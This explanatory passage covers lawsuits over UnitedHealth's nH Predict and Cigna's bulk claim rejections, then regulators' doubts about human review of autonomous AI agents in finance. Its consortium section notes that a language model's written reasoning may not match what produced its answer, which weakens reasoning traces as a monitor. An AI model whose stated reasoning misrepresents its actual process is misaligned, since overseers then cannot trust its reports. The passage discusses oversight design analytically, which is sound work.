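In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over an algorithm called nH Predict. The algorithm compares a patient with past cases to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth said the tool does not make coverage decisions and serves only as a guide.

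The complaint claimed that the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time, on the grounds that patients won about nine in ten appeals. It also claimed that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have the strongest cases, so their success rate is weak evidence of how many other denials were wrong. A supervisor could still treat it as a warning and review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

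In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue. The insurer had said in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions, so a central issue was whether they had. Evidence about how employees used nH Predict's estimates might help settle that, but an explanation of how it reached 16 days instead of 20 would not. The news organisation STAT had reported that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgement.

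Outcome data also drove the political inquiry. In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance business had increased its refusals of requests for care after a hospital stay from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise does not prove that an algorithm caused the extra refusals, because the insurer made other changes in the same period. But investigators could question the insurer about the increase, which no single patient's denial letter could have revealed.

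Records of time spent were also informative at another insurer, Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes software that flagged claims where the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article's account of its process. Patients objected that a doctor had signed the decision without considering it. The software's opacity was not the problem, since the rule behind such software can be explained in a sentence.

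### Officials' doubts about the human reviewer

Many rules still count on a person who can read an output and stop it, but some senior officials no longer think that is enough. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI systems that act on their own in markets and payments. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying that relying on a human to check every action is "unlikely to be realistic". A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives from the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered it more important to keep overall accountability.

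Firms had raised similar concerns. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities, whose views are not the Bank's. One member thought that errors may become hard to detect as firms use more AI, and that firms may need to monitor the parts of a system in real time instead of only its outputs. Another suggested that tracking a language model's reasoning could help developers see how its decisions evolved. The experiments on written reasoning are a reason to be cautious about that suggestion, because the text may not match what produced the answer.

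The FSB still supports human review. In October 2026 it called for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek a person's approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Its draft list of 12 sound practices, which is not meant to become an international standard, has separate entries for explainability and human oversight, according to an FSB presentation. Separating the two makes sense, because Cigna's doctors could have understood the rule perfectly and still not reviewed the claims.

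For now, the officials' worry applies more to trading and payments than to loans. DIGIT reports that in the 2026 UK survey, 80% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire used AI agents, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

If firms move to reviewing whole processes, their managers will need figures such as error rates, overrides and successful complaints. Explanations of individual outputs would then mostly stay in files until someone disputes a decision. To be useful then, the file would also need the inputs, the model version, the comparison group used for the explanation, and a record of what the employee saw and did. With those, an investigator could rerun the decision and check the stated reasons against the result.
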